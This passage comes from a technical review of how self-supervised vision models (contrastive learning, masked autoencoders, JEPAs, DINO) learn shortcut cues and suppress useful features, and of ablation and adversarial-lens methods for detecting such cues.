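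In the theory, each image combines a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (such as fluffy or not) and one of several irrelevant features (such as a grass or forest background). The features point in perpendicular directions, and every combination occurs equally often. The important quantity is each feature's variance, which measures how strongly it distinguishes the images.

A model needs $K+1$ dimensions to represent $K$ features and its constant term. Xue and colleagues proved that a minimum-norm model with fewer dimensions keeps only those with the largest variance, counting the constant term's variance as 1. Suppose there are four features and four dimensions. Fluffiness has a variance of 1, two irrelevant features have 0.8 and 0.7, and the class has 0.64. The model drops the class, although another model with an equally low loss would keep it. If the weaker irrelevant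 feature had a variance of 0.6, the model would drop that feature instead.

Adding dimensions solves this problem but not a second one, which arises when there are so many irrelevant features that every image has its own, and the alterations leave these untouched while slightly disturbing the class feature. The minimum-norm model then ignores the class however many dimensions it has. The irrelevant feature here is like a long random code, or a colour histogram when training uses cropping without colour distortion. Altering that feature, as colour distortion does to the histogram, fixes the problem.

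### From the linear model to photographs

Xue and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by adding random bits to images and training wider networks. On MNIST, more dimensions reduced suppression when they added only a few bits but not when they added 15, as the theory predicts.

On CIFAR-10 with two added bits, widening every layer of a ResNet-18 by a factor of 32, from 4 to 128 filters in the first block, raised probe accuracy from 34.4% to 76.7%. Much of this gain may be unrelated to suppression. Two bits allow only four codes, so about 128 images in a batch of 512 share each one. Reading the code lowers the loss from about 6.2 to 4.9 at best, and the encoder has to use the picture to lower it further. The narrow network may have been too small to do this well. Widening only the last block, by a factor of 16, is a better test because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged. This raised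 accuracy to 58.1%, although it also adds capacity.

The linear model's other assumptions are harder to apply to photographs. Real features do not occur in all combinations equally often. Cows, for example, usually stand on grass. A deep network can also combine several features in one dimension. In SimCLR, the loss acts on the output of the projection head, which had 128 dimensions in Chen, Luo and Li's ImageNet experiments, but a probe uses the encoder's features from before the head. The linear model has no separate head, so it does not show whether the size of the encoder's features or the size of the head's output matters.

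It is also uncertain whether ordinary training finds the minimum-norm solution. In simulations with the linear model, gradient descent did drop the class feature once an irrelevant feature had a larger variance, but Xue and colleagues describe the general question as unresolved. Their theory is most useful for explaining why a highly variable cue that survives the alterations is dangerous, but it can't predict which feature a large encoder will drop.

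Labels can help. On MNIST with added bits, combining the contrastive loss with a supervised version raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. The supervised version can merge subclasses that share a label, but on CIFAR-100 without added bits, the combined loss raised subclass accuracy from 26.1% to 41.4%.

### Newer remedies

*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) proposes training in stages, each of which adds new features while preserving those from earlier stages. The model then doesn't have to learn everything at once from a single loss, but an auditor would still need to check that later stages add useful features and not more nuisance cues.

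In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace InfoNCE with a loss based on the ratio of the spread between images to the spread between views of the same image. It adds up this ratio over many directions in feature space, so a second informative direction can still lower the loss. They tested this loss on simulated data in which two coordinates determined the class and sixteen others were noise. In a single run, a simple classifier reached 85.3% accuracy with their features and 58.0% with SimCLR's, compared with 50% for guessing.

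They also trained encoders on images of white blood cells and fine-tuned them to recognise a rare form of leukaemia. On 24 new patients, the new method was right for 18, while SimCLR, BYOL and DINO were each right for 16. A difference of two patients is too small to rank the methods. The test also did not identify a cue that the other encoders had learned in place of the disease, so even a larger difference would not show that suppression caused it.

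*Whence the Voice?* (2026) reports that two sound sources in a video clip compete much as the large and small digits did. It applies Xue and colleagues' account and argues that training concentrates on the stronger match between sound and picture, so the model learns the weaker one less well.

### Suppression without negatives

The ten-bit example depends on negatives, which self-distillation doesn't use. But in a preliminary experiment, Chen, Luo and Li found that random bits also suppressed other features in BYOL. They expected the same in SwAV, because the bits would let it sort images into perfect clusters.

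The student can probably match the teacher using the code alone, much as SimSiam seems to have used colour in Zini and colleagues' experiments. Suppression is therefore likely in self-distillation, but one preliminary run gives little evidence of how many bits are needed to cause it or how the effect depends on training settings.

A random code shared by an image's views could help the model spread features apart as well as match views, so DINOv3's KoLeo term, which rewards that spread, may not prevent this shortcut. Training a small version of DINOv3 with and without the added code would test this.

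## Local continuity, position and static cues in masked and predictive models

Masked and predictive models learn by filling in a missing part of an image or video. Neighbouring patches of a photograph often look alike, as do successive video frames, so a network can fill many gaps without recognising anything.

### Hiding enough of the image

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the masked autoencoder, or MAE. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and hides 147 of them at random. The encoder, a vision transformer, receives only the 49 visible patches and their positions. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's features and a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the hidden pixels. If $\Omega$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_p$ the pixels of patch $p$ and $\hat{x}_p$ the prediction, the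 loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p \in \Omega} \lVert x_p - \hat{x}_p \rVert^2,$$

up to a constant. After training, researchers discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images.

A network can fill a small hole by extending the lines and textures around it. Hiding more patches makes this harder. With 75% hidden at random, roughly one in ten hidden patches away from the image's edge has no visible patch among its eight neighbours ($0.75^8 \approx 0.10$). With 50% hidden, this is true of fewer than one in 200.

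Probe accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from 54.6% to 73.5% as He and colleagues increased the share of each image they hid to 75%, even though hiding more patches makes the training images less like the whole images the encoder receives later. Fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed between ratios of 40% and 80%, so a researcher who only fine-tuned the encoders would have missed most of the effect.

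The pattern of hidden patches mattered as well as the number.

| Hidden patches | Share hidden (%) | Probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Regular grid | 75 | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| Large blocks | 50 | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Large blocks | 75 | 63.9 | 82.8 |

The grid keeps one of every four patches, so every hidden patch touches a visible one, at least at a corner. Its lower probe accuracy fits the idea that filling in patches from their surroundings is a shortcut. But hiding 75% of the image in large blocks produced even worse features, probably because too little remained visible to infer what the blocks contained. Jigsaw puzzles also worked best when they were neither too easy nor too ambiguous.

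Neighbouring patches also reveal a hidden patch's brightness and contrast. Normalising the target pixels within each patch removes both cues from the target, and it raised MAE's probe accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9%. This resembles the normalisation of jigsaw tiles, but the gain is small. Colour distortion, which greatly helped contrastive learning, lowered MAE's probe accuracy to 71.9%. MAE does not match two views, so a shared colour histogram does not solve its task.

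As with rotation prediction, a low probe score can mean that the encoder's last layers have specialised in the training task. When He and colleagues cut MAE's decoder from eight transformer blocks to one, probe accuracy fell to 65.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. The encoder's last layers had probably taken over some of the reconstruction.

### Copying from another frame

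In a video of a motionless wall, a patch missing from one frame is usually visible in the next. *VideoMAE*, by Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), adapts MAE to clips of 16 frames. It cuts each clip into cubes of 16 by 16 pixels that span two frames, so each location has eight successive cubes.

Suppose the training hides 90% of the cubes at random. For a hidden cube in a motionless part of the picture, the chance that at least one of the other seven cubes at its location is visible is

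$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52.$$

The network could therefore fill about half of these cubes by copying. With 75% hidden, it could copy 87% of them.

Tong and colleagues instead used tube masking, which hides the same locations in every frame, so when nothing moves, the model cannot copy the hidden content from another frame. They compared masking methods by fine-tuning the encoders on the action-recognition datasets Something-Something V2 (whose classes depend mainly on motion) and Kinetics-400.

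| Masking | Share hidden (%) | Something-Something V2 (%) | Kinetics-400 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes | 90 | 69.6 | 80.0 |
| Tubes | 75 | 68.0 | 79.8 |
| Random cubes | 90 | 68.3 | 79.5 |
| Whole frames | 87.5 | 61.5 | 76.5 |

Hiding whole frames leaves two complete frames to copy from, and it gave the worst results, especially on the dataset that depends on motion. Tubes beat random cubes by much less, 1.3 and 0.5 points. Random masking at 90% still leaves many cubes that the network cannot copy, which may be enough to make it learn something other than copying.

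Tube masking, which uses the same mask in every frame, prevents copying only where there is little or no motion, because a moving object can come out from behind the mask. The experiment also measured action recognition, not whether the networks copied. A newer method, described in *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026), gained about 1% from tube masking.

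### Predicting features instead of pixels

A network that predicts pixels has to account for details such as the exact arrangement of leaves, which it often cannot predict and few later tasks need. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts features instead. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes its three parts: a context encoder that turns the visible part of the input into features, a target encoder that does the same for the hidden part, and a predictor that estimates the target features from the context features. In I-JEPA, a version for images, the two encoders process different regions of one image (*ACT-JEPA*, 2025).

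*Social-JEPA* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} = \lVert p(z_c) - \text{sg}(z_t) \rVert^2,$$

where $z_c$ and $z_t$ are the context and target features and $p$ is the predictor. The stop-gradient, sg, means that training treats the target features as fixed and adjusts only the prediction.

An encoder could make this loss zero by giving every input the same features, a failure known as collapse. The stop-gradient and a slowly changing target encoder help prevent this. Avoiding collapse only ensures that features differ between inputs, so the encoder can still learn features that are easy to predict but contain little information about the scene.

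### A background that never changes

Sobal and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, using videos of a blurred dot moving around a square. Each video had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and the network also received the dot's displacement at each step, called the action. The encoder turned the first frame into features, and the predictor then estimated the features of each later frame in turn from its previous estimate and the action. They tested whether a linear probe could read the dot's position from these features.

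The researchers added backgrounds of random pixels or CIFAR-10 photographs. In some experiments the background changed at every frame, while in others it stayed fixed throughout a video but differed between videos.

A fixed background of random noise offers an easy solution. Let $s$ be features that the encoder $g$ copies from the noise, so that $g(o_t) = s$ for every frame $o_t$. The predictor $f$ then only has to repeat its input whatever the action $a_t$, and the prediction error is

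$$\lVert f(s, a_t) - g(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 = \lVert s - s \rVert^2 = 0.$$

The team tested two losses that prevent collapse. VICReg requires each feature to vary enough across a batch and penalises correlations between features. Features that encode only independent random noise meet both requirements, so the total loss is zero even though they contain nothing about the dot. A version of SimCLR's contrastive loss allows the same solution, because the noise identifies a video just as the random code identified an image in the contrastive experiments.

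All the methods located the dot well when there was no background or when the background changed at every frame. With a fixed background, both JEPAs failed, even though the researchers tried 100 combinations of training settings for each type and level of noise. A network trained to reconstruct pixels still did well with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Such a network can't ignore the dot as easily, because leaving it out produces an error in the reconstructed picture.

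In another experiment, each video contained three dots in separate colour channels. One moved according to the actions, one moved unpredictably, and one stayed still. The table shows the error in locating each dot, in units of the square's width.

| Training | Controlled dot | Unpredictable dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
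| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| None | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

VICReg made the controlled dot harder to locate than it was with an untrained network, which is evidence of feature suppression. The SimCLR result is less clear, because its features may have recorded where the dots started but not how the actions moved the controlled one. Even a network trained with the correct positions had an error of 0.180 for the unpredictable dot, since the first frame shows only where that dot starts, and SimCLR's error was close to this for both moving dots.

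Features that change little over time are called slow features. Some are useful, such as the identity of a person in a video, while others can be a nuisance, such as a logo in the corner. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) traces feature prediction back partly to methods that encouraged the features of nearby frames to stay similar.

Sobal and colleagues suggest training on the differences between frames, or on optical flow, to remove the static background. This would also discard background information that a later task may need, and some fixed noise could remain. They suspect that a model trained on dash-cam videos might follow the clouds instead of the traffic, but they tested only the simple dot videos.

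It is unclear whether newer JEPAs have overcome this problem. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) addresses the opposite concern, that a JEPA will leave out features it cannot predict, such as the colour of a traffic light. In controlled experiments, unpredictable features could become better represented when they helped to predict other features, as a traffic light helps to predict whether cars will stop. This result gives little reason to expect a JEPA to represent the dot when the background is fixed, because the dot's position helps to predict only its own later positions.

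### Position left in the features

A transformer has no built-in information about how its patches are arranged, so researchers add each patch's position to its input. Without it, MAE's decoder could not match each placeholder to its location in the image. Position can also help with the prediction itself, since a hidden patch at the top of an outdoor photograph is probably sky. The network receives the position as input here, whereas in patch-position tasks it must infer it, and this information can persist in features meant to describe the patch's content.

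In *Franca*, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) looked for this in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They grouped patches from COCO photographs into about 65,000 clusters with similar features. For each cluster, they measured how widely its patches were spread over the image, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the cluster's patches at position $i$. On a 16-by-16 grid, a cluster that occurs equally often everywhere has an entropy of 8 bits, and one that always occurs in the same place has an entropy of zero.

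Many DINOv2 clusters had low entropy and occurred mostly at fixed positions. This is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the features encode position, because a cluster of sky patches would appear mostly at the top of photographs even if the features described only appearance.

The researchers also developed a way to remove positional information after training, called RASA. It freezes the encoder and trains a linear predictor to estimate each patch's row and column from its features $Z$. The predictor's weights define two directions in feature space, which the method makes perpendicular and of unit length. If these are $u_r$ and $u_c$, RASA replaces the features with

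$$Z' = Z - \langle Z, u_r\rangle u_r - \langle Z, u_c\rangle u_c.$$

This is the same kind of projection that Doersch and colleagues used to remove the magenta-green direction from each pixel's colour. Some positional information can remain in other directions, so RASA trains a new predictor on the remaining features and repeats the process, eight times in the final version. It then merges all the steps into the encoder's last layer, so using the encoder takes no extra computation.

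RASA increased the entropy of the clusters but had little effect on downstream tasks. One of these was in-context segmentation, which labels each patch according to the most similar labelled patches in feature space. On the base-sized Franca encoder, RASA raised the score for this task from 76.2 to 76.7 on Pascal VOC and from 35.0 to 35.3 on ADE20K. When a trained linear classifier labelled the patches instead, the scores stayed at 89.4 and 46.0.

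A likely reason is that a linear classifier can learn to ignore the directions that carry position, whereas a search for similar patches uses every direction. Position was easy to decode from these features, but the small gains suggest that it had little influence on either task. The effect could be larger in DINOv2, because Franca's training already included CyclicMask, a measure against positional bias. CyclicMask shifts the visible region of each image by a random amount, wrapping it around the edges, so that all locations are visible equally often. The step-by-step comparison of Franca's components does not test CyclicMask separately.

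RASA removes only the positional information that a linear predictor can find. It could also hurt performance where position is useful, for example in telling sky from a blue wall.

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues changed how the encoder receives positions and added a form of regularisation to avoid positional artefacts. A preliminary analysis by Venkataramanan and colleagues suggests that some positional bias remains.

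### Other problems in patch features

DINOv3's Gram term addresses the loss of local structure that Siméoni and colleagues observed in models larger than ViT-Large (about 300 million parameters). It isn't designed to remove positional bias and may even preserve it. If two patches were similar in the earlier checkpoint only because both were near the top of the image, the Gram term would tend to keep them similar.

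It also does not preserve every kind of local information. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes how well features preserve a patch's appearance from how well they match the same content across views. In a base-sized model, a Gram term that used a DINO checkpoint as its reference substantially improved matching but had limited and mixed effects on appearance. In a large model, it made appearance easier to decode from the deeper layers but did not consistently improve matching.

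DINOv2 sometimes stores information about the whole image in the features of patches with redundant content, such as plain background, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). Extra inputs called register tokens give the network another place to store it. This information may help classify the image, but an auditor who treats those patches' features as a description of the background will misread them.

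### Fine texture and global shape

Masked prediction and contrastive learning may also favour different kinds of visual detail. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared base-sized vision transformers trained with SimMIM, which predicts hidden pixels, and MoCo v3, which is contrastive. It measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches the network draws on to represent it. This distance was much greater for MoCo in the later layers. MoCo's attention tended to cover the same object whichever patch it started from, while SimMIM's stayed closer to the starting patch.

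They then applied a Fourier transform to the features, which separates gradual changes across the image (low frequencies) from abrupt ones (high frequencies). High frequencies were much weaker in MoCo's features than in SimMIM's. To test whether this affected classification, they added noise of different frequencies to ImageNet photographs. High-frequency noise, which disturbs fine detail, lowered accuracy much more for a probe on SimMIM's features than for one on MoCo's. On photographs with altered textures, MoCo also relied more on shape than SimMIM did.

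The noise test is the more direct evidence because it shows that changing fine detail alters the probe's decisions. It does not show that this detail is texture, since sharp outlines also contain high frequencies. The training loss may not be the only cause. Contrastive training often blurs the views, which trains the encoder to do without fine detail, whereas MAE works well with cropping alone.

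We would expect a preference for fine texture if a masked model fills holes by extending their surroundings, but this preference does not prove a shortcut, because predicting pixels accurately requires texture even when the network also recognises the object. Fine-tuning also considerably narrowed the differences between the two models.

Park and colleagues also found that the two kinds of training can complement each other. They combined the losses as

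$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

and tested the encoders on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal species, and on segmentation of ADE20K. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the combined model scored 68.8 and 42.2, compared with 62.1 and 35.4 for SimMIM and 66.2 and 39.7 for MoCo. Its early layers used high frequencies and its later layers low ones, so the combined training seems to have kept fine detail without making the final features depend on it as heavily.

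## Finding shortcuts by removing, adding or disguising a cue

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far by suspecting a particular cue, changing it and retraining the network. Such an experiment is an ablation if it removes or weakens one cue and leaves everything else alone. It can distinguish a shortcut from a useful cue only if the researchers measure both pretext accuracy and transfer, and if the edit changes little besides the cue.

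### The procedure

1. Name the cue precisely enough to edit it. "Colour" is too broad, because a colour fringe, a colour histogram and the red of a bird's breast need three different edits.
2. Make two versions of the training images, one with the cue and one without it.
3. Train the same network from random weights on each version, preferably several times, since many of the effects are only one or two percentage points.
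4. Measure pretext accuracy on new images prepared in the same way as the training images. For view matching and masked prediction, use the loss instead.
5. Freeze both encoders and train a probe on each, using the same unedited images, to measure transfer.

The two measurements give four main outcomes.

| Pretext accuracy without the cue | Transfer without the cue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
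| Falls | Rises | The cue was a shortcut |
| Falls | Falls | The cue was useful, or the edit also removed something useful |
| Hardly changes | Rises | The edit added helpful variety, or the cue had replaced better solutions to the same examples |
| Hardly changes | Falls | The later task needs the cue but the pretext task does not, or the edit damaged the images |

The jigsaw's edge cue followed the first pattern. *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum* (Keshav and Delattre, 2020) reports the second in a small jigsaw study with four tiles per image. Randomly shifting the tiles improved later classification more than any other treatment. Adding greyscale images and separate normalisation of each tile reduced both jigsaw and classification accuracy below what the shifts alone had achieved, probably because the extra treatments removed useful content. Normalisation alone made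 no difference to the features, although it helped most in Noroozi and Favaro's nine-tile version. The importance of a cue can therefore depend on details of the task.

If neither measurement changes, the network may have ignored the cue, or another cue may have taken its place. An encoder can also gain one feature and lose another, leaving a single transfer score unchanged, so it helps to probe the encoder on several tasks, including one that needs the cue.

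### During training or at test time

Removing a cue before training tests whether it shaped the features, while removing it from a finished model's test images tests whether the output depends on it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose logos kept a network trained to predict image rotation from learning about objects, and a classifier that uses its features is then tested on photographs without logos. Erasing logos at test time would change nothing because there are none to erase, but the features would still be poor.

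Test-time removal takes much less computation, but it can greatly exaggerate a cue's importance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a supervised network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently contained most of the necessary information, so much of the first network's drop probably came from showing it images unlike any it had trained on.

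Retraining can have the opposite fault. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that a retrained model adapts to whatever information is left, including information the original model never used. If watermarks and printed captions both reveal a photograph's orientation, a network retrained without watermarks can switch to captions and score as well as before, even if the original network relied on watermarks. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing increasing amounts of the input and looking for a sudden drop in performance, which can mark the loss of the last of several redundant features. For named cues, this would mean removing them together as well as one at a time.

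With a frozen encoder, one can also distinguish between these two by removing the cue from the images and retraining only the probe. If accuracy recovers, the encoder already had the right features, and only the first probe depended on the cue.

Average accuracy can hide how the background affects individual images. *Noise or Signal* (2020) compares a classifier's answers for the full photograph, the object on a different background, and the background alone. The background is "required" if the classifier is right on the full photograph and on the background alone, but wrong on the object with a different background. It "fools" the classifier if the classifier is right only on the object with a different background. Changing the background lowers accuracy on the first group of images and raises it on the second, so the two effects would partly cancel out in an average.

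### What else the edit changes

An edit can remove more than the cue, as when covering a watermark also covers the scene behind it. One control is to cover an area of the same size elsewhere in the photograph. Another is to train a supervised network on the edited images. If it does as well as one trained on the originals, the edited images still contain what the later task needs. The experiments with colour distortion and overlaid digits in contrastive learning both included this supervised comparison.

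The edit can also make images unfamiliar, or leave a mark that becomes a new cue. A sham edit controls for this by applying the same processing without removing the cue's information. If the ablation blurs the colour fringes and saves the images again as JPEG files, the comparison images should go through the same compression. A closer control keeps the cue in every image but makes it uninformative. In a rotation task, for instance, every image could have an arrow that points in a random direction.

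Removing a cue usually makes the pretext task harder, and difficulty affects features even when no shortcut exists. Researchers can control for this by changing the difficulty by a similar amount without changing the cue. In Noroozi and Favaro's jigsaw, using fewer permutations made the puzzle easier by about as much as closing the gap between tiles, and harmed detection about two thirds as much. Much of the harm attributed to edges may therefore have come from the easier puzzle. Difficulty does not explain the harm from the brightness cue, which barely changed jigsaw accuracy.

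### Planting a cue

Adding a cue avoids some of these problems because the original content is still there. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), for example, adds the same string of digits to an image and its caption. The digits are extra information, so if performance falls, the model has learned them in place of something useful.

Minderer and colleagues planted two cues in the CIFAR-10 rotation task. The small corner arrow cut probe accuracy from 81.8% to 17.8%. Shifting the colour channels relative to each other across the whole image, which imitates chromatic aberration, cut it to 19.3%. A cue that covers only a few pixels can evidently lower accuracy as much as one that covers the whole image.

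Both cues were present in every image and always matched the correct class. Natural cues are seldom so reliable, so it helps to plant the same cue at several levels of reliability. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this with traces of JPEG compression in supervised training on ImageNet. They assigned each class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. An image received its class's combination with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise. At $p = 0$, the settings were unrelated to the classes, but every image still went through the extra compression, so this condition served as a sham edit.

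A probe could hardly detect the JPEG settings from the features when $p$ was zero, but detected them better as $p$ increased. Weak correlations did not noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but strong ones did. Accuracy rose on test photographs compressed according to the same class assignments. This contrast is good evidence that the networks used the compression traces to recognise classes.

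The experiment also suggests that an auditor can define a cue too narrowly, because a network that learns to detect one faint trace in images may learn to detect many others. Only the JPEG settings were deliberately linked to the classes, but the features also became better predictors of whether an image had been resized, which company made the camera and what the aperture was.

In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues changed the correlation by choosing images instead of editing them. They selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs in which the link between topic and camera settings was strong, natural or weak, and trained CLIP-style networks, which match images to captions, on them. When the networks were used to find images of the same subject, camera differences interfered most with those trained on the strongly linked set. Selecting images leaves no editing marks,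 but it changes the mix of topics, which could explain part of the difference.

Neither experiment trained a self-supervised network. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that DINO-family encoders are less sensitive to such traces because their training has no semantic targets, but still somewhat sensitive because the traces help to match views. A planted-cue test of such an encoder would therefore have to vary how much the trace helps to match views, rather than how well it predicts the class.

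### A lens that hides easy cues

All these experiments require someone to suspect the cue first. Minderer and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by training a second network, called a lens, to alter each image in ways that make the pretext task harder. They assumed that the cues a network learns first are also the easiest for another network to learn to hide.

The lens is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then expands it again, with connections that carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Its output is added to the original image, so an output of zero leaves the image unchanged. The lens has 3.9 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million in the encoder it was paired with.

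Let $G$ be the lens, $F$ the encoder with its prediction layer, and $y_i$ the pretext label of image $x_i$. The encoder learns to minimise the task loss on altered images,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = \sum_i \ell\big(F(G(x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

while the lens learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - G(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The first term, the adversarial loss, rewards the lens for making the encoder fail. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the researchers also used a version that pushes the encoder toward the answer with the lowest predicted probability. The second term, the reconstruction loss, is the sum of squared changes to the pixels. Without it, the lens could make the task impossible by erasing the image.

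The constant $\lambda$ controls how heavily the lens is penalized for changing pixels. When it is high, the lens makes only small changes that do a lot of damage to the task. When the researchers trained lenses for rotation prediction at different values, a lens with $\lambda = 2560$ altered a dog's eyes and nose, while lenses with lower values, such as 320, also altered its legs. Lowering $\lambda$ step by step therefore gives a rough ranking of the cues the encoder uses, although the ranking also reflects how many pixels each cue covers.

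The encoder trains on both the original and altered images, except in one task where there was too little memory. For later tasks, the probe receives the features of both versions of each image.

On CIFAR-10, the lens raised probe accuracy to 76.8% with the planted arrow and 73.5% with the colour shift, recovering most of the loss.

### Gains on ordinary photographs

The researchers then trained encoders on ImageNet with four pretext tasks. One of them, Exemplar, is an early form of view matching that trains the encoder to give similar features to eight altered copies of an image. The researchers kept the remedies that each task's inventors had recommended, so any gain was beyond what those remedies already provided.

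They also compared the lens with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way to make training harder. FGSM changes each pixel by a small amount in the direction that increases the loss, without a second network. This control shows how much of the gain might come from adversarial changes in general. The table gives probe accuracy on ImageNet and on Places205, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and coasts.

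| Pretext task | ImageNet: neither / FGSM / lens (%) | Places205: neither / FGSM / lens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6 / 48.1 / 48.6 | 39.2 / 39.8 / 40.6 |
| Exemplar | 43.7 / 44.6 / 46.1 | 41.2 / 39.9 / 42.4 |
| Patch position | 40.2 / 41.9 / 42.1 | 41.1 / 41.6 / 42.4 |
| Jigsaw | 37.2 / 39.3 / 40.9 | 39.0 / 38.8 / 40.9 |

The lens improved every result, by 1.8 to 3.7 points on ImageNet and 1.2 to 2.0 on Places205. On ImageNet, FGSM achieved much of the same gain, and nearly all of it for patch position. The case for the lens is stronger on Places205, where FGSM helped little or made results worse. The researchers tried five values of $\lambda$ for each task and reported the best, which slightly favours the lens over the baseline, but they gave FGSM the same advantage.

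Combining two sets of features does not explain the improvement. The baseline probe received two copies of its own features, so both probes had the same number of inputs, and the lens also helped when the probe used only the features of altered images. For rotation, combining the two sets lowered accuracy on Places205 from 41.8% with the altered images alone to 40.6%.

With the lens, the encoders also classified more cue-conflict images by shape in all four tasks. These images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Minderer and colleagues interpret this result as a sign of more meaningful features. Tests that suppress one cue at a time can be an alternative to cue-conflict images.

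### What the lens hid

The lens outputs an image, so people can see what it changed. For rotation, it hid text, watermarks, and the heads and feet of animals. On average, it noticeably changed the corners of the image, where logos often are. For Exemplar, it changed the colour of the whole image, so the encoder had probably been matching copies by their overall colour.

The two patch-based tasks had different colour cues. For patch position, the lens mostly altered colour fringes at sharp edges, as expected if the cue was chromatic aberration. For the jigsaw, it made diffuse colour changes toward the image borders and also altered brightness edges, which suggests that the jigsaw network was matching colours and lines across neighbouring tiles. The usual colour treatments may therefore help the two tasks for different reasons.

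To check this, the researchers removed some of the manual remedies and trained again. The lens made up for the loss of random greyscale conversion in every task that used it, and Exemplar did better without greyscale than with it. For patch position, the lens partly replaced the random shifts of the patches, but not the separate standardisation of each patch's colours.

The lens can also expose differences between datasets. The team trained rotation networks on a million frames from YouTube videos, which contain more logos, credits and black bars than ImageNet does. These networks had lower probe accuracy on ImageNet than networks trained on ImageNet, and adding the lens made up about half of the difference. On Places205, the YouTube network with a lens did about as well as the ImageNet network without one.

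The images that the ImageNet lens changed much more than the YouTube lens did were all of dogs, which are unusually common in ImageNet. The YouTube lens concentrated on strong horizontal and vertical edges, possibly because of black bars, and was more sensitive to overlaid text. Both lenses seem to have found what was common in the training data. But a dog's face is useful content, so the lens does not distinguish a nuisance cue from an object that appears often.

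### Where the lens falls short

Every lens that Minderer and colleagues tried lowered SimCLR's probe accuracy on ImageNet from the baseline of 68.9%, and the weakest lens lowered it least. The lens mainly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, much like the alterations that SimCLR's designers had already tuned by hand. When the researchers switched off SimCLR's colour distortion and blur, the lens did improve accuracy, but not above the original level.

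Hiding these cues improved some other results, though it would have looked like a mistake from ImageNet accuracy alone. The share of shape-based decisions rose from 28.9% to over 40%, and the mean score on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5 after fine-tuning. The score for natural images fell slightly, from 51.1 to 50.0, while the score for tasks about the structure of a scene rose from 33.8 to 40.2.

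A more basic limit comes from the reconstruction loss, which depends on how many pixels change and by how much, regardless of whether the change affects the meaning of the image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a logo covers 500 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Changing all three colour channels of the logo by 0.5 adds $500 \times 3 \times 0.5^2 = 375$ to the loss, while changing the whole image by only 0.1 adds about 1,505. The loss therefore penalises hiding a logo much less than slightly changing the overall colour, which is probably why the lens could not replace colour standardisation in the patch-position task.

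The lens can still hide a global cue if doing so hurts the pretext task enough, as it did with the planted colour shift and in Exemplar. But it may miss a cue that the encoder can easily use if altering that cue requires a large change to the image. It may also hide a small, useful detail such as a dog's eyes. The cues it hides are therefore only candidate shortcuts, and each needs its own ablation.

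### Hiding a cue only some of the time

The features can still encode some information about a cue that disappears only occasionally. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) studied this with a viewmaker, a network that learns to alter the views in contrastive learning to make them as hard as possible to match. Unlike the lens, it also takes random numbers as input, so it changes the same image differently each time. A limit on the total change keeps it from destroying the image.

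Researchers added coloured shapes, digits or letters to CIFAR-10 images and trained SimCLR with either its usual augmentations or learned ones. They then trained separate probes to recognise the original object and the added symbol.

| Training images | Object: usual / learned (%) | Planted symbol: usual / learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 86.2 / 84.5 | – |
| With shapes | 76.0 / 79.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
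| With digits | 58.8 / 69.3 | 86.7 / 94.3 |
| With letters | 74.8 / 71.9 | 94.1 / 96.9 |

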